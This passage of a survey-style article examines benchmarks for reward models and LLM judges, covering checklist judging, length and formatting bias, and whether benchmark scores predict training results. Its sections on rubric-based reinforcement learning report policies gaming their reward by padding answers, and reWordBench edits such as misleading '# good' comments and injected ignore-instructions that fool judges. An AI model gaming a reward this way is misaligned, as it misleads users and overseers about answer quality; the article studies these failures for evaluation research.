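The three models' order differs between the two benchmarks, as do their scores. The Skywork model is the worst of the three on WEval and the best on IF-RewardBench without a checklist.

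Qwen2.5-72B reaches only 0.052 even on single messages without a checklist, so conversations and system prompts explain little of the gap. Human scores are also lower on IF-RewardBench, which suggests that its answers are harder to tell apart.

The two benchmarks differ mainly in how they produce worse answers. WEval removes some requirements from the prompt before a model writes the worse answer. If a cover letter prompt no longer includes its 150-word limit, the letter may run to 400 words. In IF-RewardBench, one model answers the same full prompt eight times. The prompt always includes the word limit, so the worse letter might have 156 words. A near miss like this counts as a failure and can decide the gold order.

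The number of missed requirements matters less than expected. Of the ten pairs in a WEval ranking, four have prompts that differ by only one deletion. The Skywork model reverses 1.23 pairs per query, so even if all its errors fell on those four, it would order 69% of them correctly, well above its 57% to 59% on IF-RewardBench. For Qwen2.5-72B, the same calculation gives at least 92%.

IF-RewardBench has more than five requirements per prompt, and two answers may differ in only one of them, so the reward model has to detect a small failure among many requirements that both answers meet. Taking all the answers from one model does not by itself make a test this hard. RewardBench 2 also does this in its Precise Instruction Following domain, but each prompt there adds just one requirement, and Wen and colleagues report that the Skywork model picks the right one of four answers 64.4% of the time.

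Length doesn't help reward models guess the order of answers on IF-RewardBench as a whole. If it does help on WEval, it could widen the gap further.

IF-RewardBench is also closer to how reward models are used in practice, which is to compare several attempts at the same prompt. Another problem with WEval is that its best models have almost reached the human score. The 7B model's tau is 1.1 points below the annotators', a difference of one pair in every 18 queries, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

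## Checking one requirement at a time

A low tau shows that a judge orders answers badly, but not which requirements it gets wrong. Researchers can find these by having the judge decide whether an answer meets each requirement and comparing every verdict with a human one. IF-RewardBench has the data for this, because its gold rankings come mostly from human verdicts on single requirements.

### Two F1 scores and a correlation

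Each verdict falls into one of four groups, with these counts:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Human: met | a | b |
| Human: not met | c | d |

The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right, a/(a + c), with the share of met requirements that the judge recognizes, a/(a + b). It is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F1 for "met" = 2a / (2a + b + c)

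The F1 score for "not met" does the same for failures:

F1 for "not met" = 2d / (2d + b + c)

The first score is high for almost any judge because the answers in IF-RewardBench meet 74.6% of their requirements. Out of 1,000 requirements, a judge that labels every one "met" would be right on 746 and wrong on 254. It would score (2 × 746) / (2 × 746 + 254) = 0.85 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

The 0.85 is approximate because Wen and colleagues calculate both scores separately for each instruction, over about 38 verdicts, and then average them. The exact figure is probably slightly lower, because such a judge loses more on instructions with many failures than it gains on those with few.

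The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts at once:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

It is 1 if every verdict is right and averages 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the human ones. For a judge that always outputs "met", the formula gives 0/0, which researchers usually count as 0.

The two F1 columns below are the published averages. The other columns are rough estimates, calculated as if those averages came from a single pool of verdicts.

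| Judge | F1, "met" | F1, "not met" | Failures caught | Met requirements wrongly failed | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% | 5% | 0.67 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 59% | 5% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 54% | 8% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 37% | 4% | 0.43 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 17% | 7% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 31% | 26% | 0.05 |
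| Always "met" | about 0.85 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

On the first score, Qwen-2.5-72B matches a judge that never reads the answer, and Gemini-3-Pro is only about 0.06 higher. The second score separates them clearly. Qwen-2.5-72B misses about five out of six failures, so most of its verdicts are right only because most requirements are met.

The second score can mislead too. Llama-3.1-8B scores higher on it than Qwen-2.5-72B, mainly because it labels requirements "not met" more often. A judge that gave that label at random half the time would score about 0.34. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest estimated MCC of the tested models in the table, close to the value for guessing.

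Wen and colleagues use the MCC to compare types of requirement because some types are met less often than others. A judge that always said "met" would have an F1 for "met" of 0.95 on a type with 90% of requirements met, and 0.75 on a type with 60%.

Judges generally did better on numerical and format requirements than on situation and style, where they also fell furthest behind people. Unlike a 1,000-word limit, a requirement to sound like Churchill can be met to varying degrees, and Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may not suit such requirements. Judges also did worse on chains of tasks and conditional requirements than on single requirements or several that apply at once.

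### Cases on which judges disagree

A checklist of requirements is also called a rubric. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, an answer and one requirement. They took 4,273 instructions with 20,685 requirements from six older tests and had a randomly chosen open model answer each instruction. They did not edit the answers, so the failures are ones the models actually made.

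Language models then produced the labels in three steps:

1. Four judges marked each answer's whole checklist in one pass. The team dropped every requirement on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges reconsidered each disputed requirement by itself and gave reasons. The 2,034 cases on which they now agreed became the easy set.
3. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons for the remaining cases and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 cases on which these two agreed became the hard set, and the team dropped the rest.

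Pan and colleagues chose this method by testing it on 506 human-labeled cases. When the four judges were unanimous, their verdict matched the human label 96.6% of the time. On disputed cases, the match rate was 69.5% for a majority vote and 85.4% for the two reasoning models when they agreed. In a check of 160 cases from the finished benchmark, human annotators agreed with 85.0% of its labels (kappa 0.70), so a judge that always agreed with those annotators would score only about 85% on these cases.

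The results use balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on failed ones. Always saying "met" gets 50%.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Not tested | 84.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Not tested | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
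| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | Not tested |

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following tests use as their judge, does little better than chance on the hard set. Although o3 ranks first, this is weak evidence that it is the best judge, because o3 also helped make the labels.

Pan and colleagues also compared ways of judging on a sample from both sets:

| What the judge does | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
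|---|---|---|
| Marks the whole checklist, no reasons | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Marks the whole checklist, with reasons | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Marks one requirement at a time, no reasons | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| Marks one requirement at a time, with reasons | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Separate verdicts with reasons are clearly best here, but the sample is biased toward them. It contains only requirements that judges disagreed on when they marked a whole checklist, and many of its labels come from separate verdicts with reasons. The gain on ordinary requirements is probably smaller. Wen and colleagues had judges mark the whole checklist at once, citing earlier work in which this was cheaper and worked better for reasoning models.

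The choice of judge can matter more than the method. When three judges marked whole checklists without giving reasons, the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B scored 55% with GPT-5.1 and 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges marked each requirement separately and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

RubricEval partly contradicts IF-RewardBench on which requirements are hard. Role-playing is hard in both, but the four judges that Pan and colleagues compared by requirement type average 78% accuracy on format and 81% on style and tone. The way requirements were selected may explain this. Judges usually agree on obvious format requirements, so the first selection step removes them and leaves only the awkward ones.

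### Who writes the checklist

Both benchmarks give the judge a finished checklist. In practice a judge often has to write its own, and *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse judges do when they have to. Its 1,147 answer pairs come from older benchmarks, including PPE and RewardBench 2. The researchers kept pairs with complex instructions, pairs in which the worse answer looked better (for example, because it was at least 1.5 times as long), and pairs that had led judges into faulty reasoning.

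Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no requirements for each instruction without seeing the answers. Two people worked separately, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each judge then chose the better answer under three conditions: with no checklist, with a checklist it had written itself, and with the human-written checklist.

| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
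| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a checklist, two judges do worse than random choice because the selection favors pairs with attractive wrong answers. The selection also widens the gap between the last two columns relative to ordinary pairs, but a gap of 22 to 28 points for every judge is too large to dismiss.

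The checklists that judges generate are often long, yet omit much of what people require. Zhang and colleagues compared five generation methods, which recovered 26% to 54% of the human requirements. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched no human requirement. Using more computation to generate checklists didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four generated checklists and 46.8% with 32. In contrast, Gemini-3-Flash's score rose from 75.4% with two human requirements to 85.3% with eight.

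One user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into a MongoDB query. The human checklist required the answer to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic. The generated checklist required particular software libraries, so the judge rejected an honest partial solution and accepted code falsely presented as complete.

Even with the human checklist, judges get at least one pair in seven wrong. In one case, the checklist required a complete replacement for a function. The judge found that one answer lacked it but chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. In another, both answers met every requirement, so they tied on the checklist and the judge invented a new criterion.

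### Training on checklist scores

The last case points to a more basic objection to checklists, which is that an answer can meet every listed requirement and still be wrong, padded or confusing, because nobody can list everything that makes an answer good. Missing requirements may do little harm when a judge compares existing answers, but they matter more in training, which pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score.

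In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. A judge marked each requirement on a checklist, and the reward was the weighted share of requirements that the answer met. Reward hacking means that a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. The researchers looked separately for hacking that exploited the judge's mistakes and hacking that exploited gaps in the checklist.

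Three stronger models marked the same answers to find the training judge's mistakes. At regular points in training, the researchers took the requirements that the judge had just started marking as met and calculated the share that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting part of a requirement as the whole, crediting something the answer only implied, and accepting a related but different point.

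A better judge did not make up for what the checklist left out. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

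Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the checklists mostly reward additions. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight was on requirements that an answer contain something, and only 8.6% was on requirements that it be correct or leave something out. The trained policy met 42.5% of the first kind, compared with 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the second. They note that this correlation does not prove the cause.

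### Two explanations and their remedies

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and attributes much of it to adding up scores for individual requirements. In its main medical experiment, training raised the share of requirements covered from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness, scored on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion required that the reply not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

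Summing checklist scores lets minor items make up for a missing essential one. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to test how the reward changed. Naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

Their remedy, ProRubric, divides the checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every requirement in it. An answer also loses a group's credit if it triggers that group's failure clause, for example by delaying urgent care. Suppose a checklist has ten equally important requirements in two groups of five, and the first group includes calling an ambulance. One answer meets all five requirements in the first group and none in the second, while another meets every requirement except calling an ambulance.

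| Answer | Sum | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Meets only the first group | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Meets everything except the call | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Grouping removes the second answer's lead but doesn't make it score lower than the first, because the group scores are still added together. The measured gains were similarly limited. ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, with coverage at 35.0, but the untrained model's appropriateness was 54.1. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole checklist did about as well as ProRubric, at 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter raised appropriateness only slightly, to 27.1.

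The damage also depends on the subject. With the ordinary sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue, but rose by 16 points in writing.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty for unnecessary and false content. Its reward, FORK, splits an answer into sentences and calculates precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and checklist coverage, as in an F1 score, so a very low value on either one makes the whole reward low.

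To decide which sentences are necessary, FORK gives each requirement one unit of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. Four sentences that repeat the same point get a quarter each. A sentence whose total credit falls below a threshold counts as unnecessary.

The table gives results for medical questions. GPT-5.4 compared each trained policy with the untrained model without using a checklist.

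| Reward in training | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard checklist score | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general requirements added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| New requirements added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
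| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The third row helps to decide between the two explanations. The two general requirements covered what the checklists lacked, that every part of an answer be necessary and correct. Adding them to the sum as two more items hardly changed the result. Filling the gaps in a checklist therefore does little good if other items can still outweigh the new ones. Gaps matter too, since no method of combining requirements can penalize a fault that none of them covers.

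FORK still has part of that problem. It uses the checklist to determine what is necessary, so a true and useful warning that the checklist's writers forgot would count as unnecessary and lower the reward. Training on an overall preference avoids this, and the resulting policy wins almost as often but covers fewer of the requirements.

### Agreement among judges

These training experiments use language models to judge the quality of answers, and two of them use judges from several companies to guard against the quirks of any one judge. Agreement among judges is reassuring only if it also means that they agree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) tested whether it does.

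Five judges from three companies marked a sample of answers. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the parts of each checklist on which the judges disagreed most, to make them clearer. It did not see any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other parts chosen at random. The tests covered news summaries, medical conversations and casual dialogue.

Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. On news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646. Kendall's tau between the judges' average scores and expert ratings changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standard Han and Kim set in advance.

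Rewriting the random parts hardly changed how much the judges agreed with each other on summaries. Their agreement with the experts was slightly higher than after the targeted rewriting (a tau of 0.516 against 0.494), but that difference could be chance.

A likely reason is that the rewriting model had no information about how the human raters had interpreted the checklist. If a checklist requires a summary to contain the "important" facts, a rewrite might define these as the facts in the article's first paragraph. The judges would then agree with each other more often, even if the experts had meant something else.

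Agreement among judges can still be useful. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, unanimous verdicts nearly always matched human labels, but those judges had judged separately, without a rewrite that steered them toward one reading. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear requirements, then consulting a few human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those requirements mean.

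## Right preferences for wrong reasons: length, style and wording

A reward model can rank two answers correctly without detecting what makes one better. If the better answer is longer in 90% of a benchmark's pairs, a program that always picks the longer answer would score 90%, and nobody could tell from that score that it fails whenever the worse answer is longer.

Reward models pick up cues such as length from their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that the preferred answer is longer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on these pairs turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

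A benchmark can show whether a reward model relies on length, style or wording by varying these features while keeping correctness fixed. If the model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one only when the correct one is longer, it is relying on length.

### Nine comparisons for every prompt

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, applied this idea to length and to Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. Their benchmark has 441 prompts on safety, 529 on mathematics, 228 on code and 183 from general chat. (One of their tables gives 129 for chat, but the published percentages fit only 183.)

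GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For chat, the team had it insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. In one pair, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. For code and mathematics, the team sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

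GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to produce three versions: the original with Markdown, the same text without Markdown, and a short summary. The right chat answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in these versions. Three right and three wrong versions make nine comparisons, which fall into three levels:

- Easy: the right answer has the fuller style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
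- Hard: the wrong answer has the fuller style.

A reward model that judged only correctness would score the same on all three levels, while one that always preferred the fuller style would score 100% on easy and 0% on hard.

The nine percentages below are invented, but their averages match the real chat results of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B to within 0.2 points. Each cell shows how often the reward model prefers the right answer.

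| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: short** | 78% | 24% | 16% |
| **Right answer: detailed** | 96% | 81% | 62% |
| **Right answer: Markdown** | 97% | 91% | 81% |

The average of all nine cells is 69.6%, well above the 50% expected from random choice, but the three hard cells, in the upper right, average 34%. Given a short correct answer and a longer wrong one, the model chooses the wrong one four times out of five.

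The same reward model could get very different overall scores, depending on how a benchmark mixes these cases. The model would score 94.7% if the right answer always had the fuller style, but about 70% if the right answer had it in 60% of pairs and the wrong answer had it in the other 40%.

### Scores in 2024 and since

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Of the 20 with the highest averages, 13 scored below 50% on the hard comparisons.

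| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 13B, trained on HH-RLHF | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

The Skywork model has the highest average, but its hard score is only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the right answer is the plainer one. A high hard score can therefore come from a bias against long answers, and the gap between the easy and hard scores is a better sign of bias than either score alone.

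The two Tulu models started from the same language model and were each trained on 60,000 preference pairs. They differ only in where those pairs came from, so the data must account for most of the 34-point gap between their hard scores. The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes favors detailed, formatted answers much more strongly than the one trained on HH-RLHF, another collection of human preferences.

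Later models score much higher on RM-Bench. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of small reward models on 26 million pairs selected with help from people and language models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 74.4 on RM-Bench, compared with 67.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024. An eight-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 averages 82.6. The best model in a comparison by Wang and colleagues scores 97.6 on easy, 96.9 on normal and 93.5 on hard, so there is little room left for RM-Bench scores to distinguish the top models.

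Not every new reward model shows this progress. Wang and colleagues trained one from Gemma 2 9B on about 77,000 older Skywork pairs, and it scored 42.4 on hard.

### What happens when developers correct for length

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without collecting new data. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on easy, normal and hard comparisons. They used these estimates to reweight the pairs so that the hard score would rise, even if the easy score fell, and retrained the model.

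| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Reweighted training | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The reweighting shrank the gap between easy and hard from 45 points to 17 but moved the average by half a point, so the average alone barely shows its effect.

A model that stops relying on length will probably lose some accuracy on easy comparisons, because it had got some of those pairs right by luck. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that earlier corrections consistently raised hard scores and lowered easy ones. *SteerRM* (2026) takes a narrower approach and suppresses internal features that respond to Markdown. On a Gemma-based model, this raised the hard score from 39.1 to 44.8 and left the normal score almost unchanged.

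A correction can also go too far. Some of RM-Bench's safety prompts only look dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the right response is to help rather than refuse. Helpful answers are usually longer than refusals, so a penalty on length works against the right response. After the reweighting, the model had learned to favor the shorter reply. Its accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy comparisons and from 92.2% to 75.4% on normal ones, but rose from 74.9% to 89.1% on hard ones.

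### Changing the words but not the meaning

Length and layout are two of the cues a reward model might use. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) looked for others by editing the prompts and answers of the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some edits add harmless text or spaces, some imitate everyday noise such as typos, and some target code, mathematics or safety. They measured the drop in pairwise accuracy on the pairs to which each edit applies.

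The table shows the accuracy of a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and a generative one, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, before and after nine of the edits.

| Edit | Scalar, 8B | Generative, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks around each text | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
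| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Right answer quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 95% → 81% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| The other program pasted in where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

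The mathematics result shows a flaw in RewardBench. In its mathematics questions, all the right answers put the final result in a box, and all the wrong answers put it under a heading. A program that looked only for the box would score 100%. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, both models lost accuracy, so part of their original score came from the format.

Edits can also raise accuracy. Adding "# bad" to every line of both programs took another scalar model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 70% to 91%, even though the edit carries no information about which program works.

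The drop in accuracy after an edit understates how many preferences change, because wrong choices that become right offset right choices that become wrong. If an edit reverses eight right choices and five wrong ones out of 100, accuracy falls by three points although 13 preferences have changed.

Wu and colleagues also found that 18 of the 28 edits changed which of the seven scalar models was most accurate. Several of these models started within a point or two of one another, so a small change could reorder them. The large drops in accuracy are better evidence that RewardBench scores overstate ability.

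As a remedy, the team trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase y′ similar scores. For a prompt x and a human rating s, the loss is

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where α determines how much the paraphrase matters. On Chat Hard, the average drop fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. Slightly more than half of that improvement came from a lower starting point, as accuracy on the unedited pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the edited pairs did rise, from 54.1% to 57.7%, even though most of the edits were not paraphrases.

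### Research reports of equal length

A benchmark can also hold length nearly constant instead of varying it. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for the long reports that AI research agents write after searching the web. The team collected reports from 19 families of systems on tasks from two older benchmarks, and had language models score them with those benchmarks' rubrics. They kept groups of reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10% and whose scores were fairly close. Three annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them then ranked the reports within each group. The annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team dropped the cases that remained unsettled.

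The benchmark contains 160 pairs of reports, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. For the groups of three and four, it measures how often a model picks the best report and how often it ranks the whole group correctly.

| Model | Pairs | Best of 3 | Order of 3 | Best of 4 | Order of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, judge | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 | 81.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, judge | 81.3 | 84.8 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 60.6 |
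| GPT-4.1, judge | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, scalar | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scalar | 68.1 | 66.7 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 30.3 |
| Random choice | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 4.2 |

Liu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that judges do better than dedicated reward models. That holds for the strongest judges, although Gemini-2.5-Flash may benefit from being related to Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scored many of the reports. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4.1. Its published average is 71.3, against 63.8 for the best scalar model, but those averages count each pair twice. Counting each pair once gives 64.7 and 62.9.

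Judges did much worse when they scored each report separately instead of comparing reports. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on pairs fell from 80.0% to 50.6%. The judges gave most reports 80 or 85 points, which produced many ties, and the benchmark counts a tie as a mistake.

### Why the judges were wrong

To find out why judges erred, Liu, Zhong and colleagues read 52 wrong verdicts by three judges on 20 hard cases. They then had a language model classify all of these judges' wrong verdicts. On the cases that people had also labeled, the model agreed with them about 87% of the time.

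| Kind of error | By hand | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Uses criteria that are not in the rubric | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Lacks or misunderstands a fact | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Overlooks missing or invented sources | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| Takes length or layout for quality | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| Other, such as a verdict without reasons | 13.5% | 12.1% |

In one case of the most common kind, the question was whether small language models learn more from reinforcement learning or from imitating larger models. The rubric gave most weight to explaining why imitation works better. All three judges instead chose a report with newer sources and more figures. They had not seen the rubric, so this is partly a disagreement about what matters in a report. A human reader without the rubric might have made the same choice.

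Other cases are plain mistakes. Two reports on Chinese films gave the same correct box-office figure, in units of 100 million yuan. One judge read the unit as a billion, called the figure fabricated, and held it against only one of the reports. Another judge praised a report for its precise numbers while admitting that its citations might not be real.

Only four of the 52 errors came from length or layout, but the benchmark was built to limit such errors, so the low count doesn't show that the bias is rare. In the published example, DeepSeek-V3 still preferred a 27-kilobyte report with diagrams and code blocks to a better one of 6.2 kilobytes. That pair should not have passed the 10% length filter unless web links account for most of the difference in size.

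### Correct verdicts with unsound reasons

Because generative reward models explain their choices, researchers can also check the explanations. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers comfort and some advice in bullet points, and the other lectures about the physiology of anxiety. A reward model that picks the comforting answer because of its bullet points is right for a bad reason, and might pick the lecture if someone reformatted it.

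To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair in three existing benchmarks. Gemini-3-Pro then extracted the decisive differences from the reference, such as a calculation error, and checked whether the reward model's explanation identified them. The check has only two outcomes, sound or unsound. Three figures follow from it:

- Label accuracy is the share of all pairs with a correct verdict.
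- Spurious correctness is the share of the correct verdicts that have unsound reasons.
- The fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and sound reasons.

They are related by

fidelity score = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

The table gives results on pairs from RewardBench 2.

| Model | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
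| Gemini-3-Pro | 92.0 | 1.7 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 92.6 | 3.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 90.2 | 13.9 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9 | 20.1 | 70.2 |
| RRM-32B | 88.5 | 36.7 | 56.0 |

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B are almost equal in accuracy but differ by 14 points in fidelity. Lai and colleagues also link this difference to how policies trained with the two models performed. Reasoning before the verdict led GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give unsound explanations less often, but led DeepSeek-V3.2 to give them more often on all three benchmarks.

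Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, but spurious correctness, where the verdict is right but the reasons are unsound, rose from 20.1% to 29.0%. When they also required sound reasons for the reward, accuracy rose to 92.0% and spurious correctness fell to 14.6%.

The fidelity score depends heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the references, graded the explanations and came first on this benchmark. Its references are least trustworthy for PPE, whose votes came without reasons, so Gemini-3-Pro had to make them up. If a voter had simply liked the longer answer, the reference would still give a more respectable reason. A model's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached its verdict. For example, a model could learn to mention empathy in its explanations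 while still choosing responses because they use bullet points.

### Unnatural rewrites and useful formatting

Tests that vary a cue assume that the edit changes nothing else, but this is hard to guarantee. RM-Bench's short chat answers are summaries of about 40 tokens, made from answers of several hundred. If the summary of a wrong answer leaves out the inserted error, both short answers are correct and neither should be preferred. Liu, Yao and colleagues describe how people checked the original chat answers, but don't say whether the summaries of wrong answers kept the errors.

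Shortening can also make a right answer less useful. In the hardest chat comparisons, the right answer has about 40 tokens and the wrong one almost 500, and the wrong one may contain just one mistake in an otherwise helpful text. Some users would prefer the long answer, so a reward model that prefers it is not necessarily biased. In mathematics, a summary may omit steps the reader needs to check the result.

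The edits in reWordBench have similar limits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge checking only a small sample of the paraphrases by hand. A paraphrase can also spoil an answer whose exact wording matters, such as a poem. Few policies write with Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones or label their own code "# bad", but a policy that happened to write "# good" after its code during training could learn to do it every time if the reward model favored it.

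Both benchmarks also test only the cues their designers thought of. Liu, Yao and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation, a bias that RM-Bench doesn't measure.

RM-Bench also doesn't show how much formatting should count. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow than a single block of text, so users have good reason to prefer them. Readability is one of the four qualities behind many of the gold rankings in DeepResearch RewardBench, so a judge there is right to give some credit for clear structure. But RM-Bench always compares a right answer with a wrong one. A reward model whose scores don't depend on layout could get a perfect score and still be no help in choosing between two correct recipes. Testing that would require human choices between equally correct answers in different styles.

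## Does a benchmark score predict results in use?

A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score assumes that a higher score means better answers in use. To test this assumption, researchers use each of several reward models for best-of-N sampling or training and compare the results with the benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | Use | Reward models | Agreement between score and result |
|---|---|---|---|
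| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | Pearson's r of 0.87 |
| IF-RewardBench | Best-of-8 | 15 | Somers' D of 0.83 |
| Personalized RewardBench | Best-of-16 | 6 | Spearman's rho of 0.26 |
| PPE | DPO | 9 | Pearson's r of 0.77 |
| RewardBench 2 | PPO | 17 | Only the worst reward models stand out |
| WEval | GRPO | 3 | Same order |

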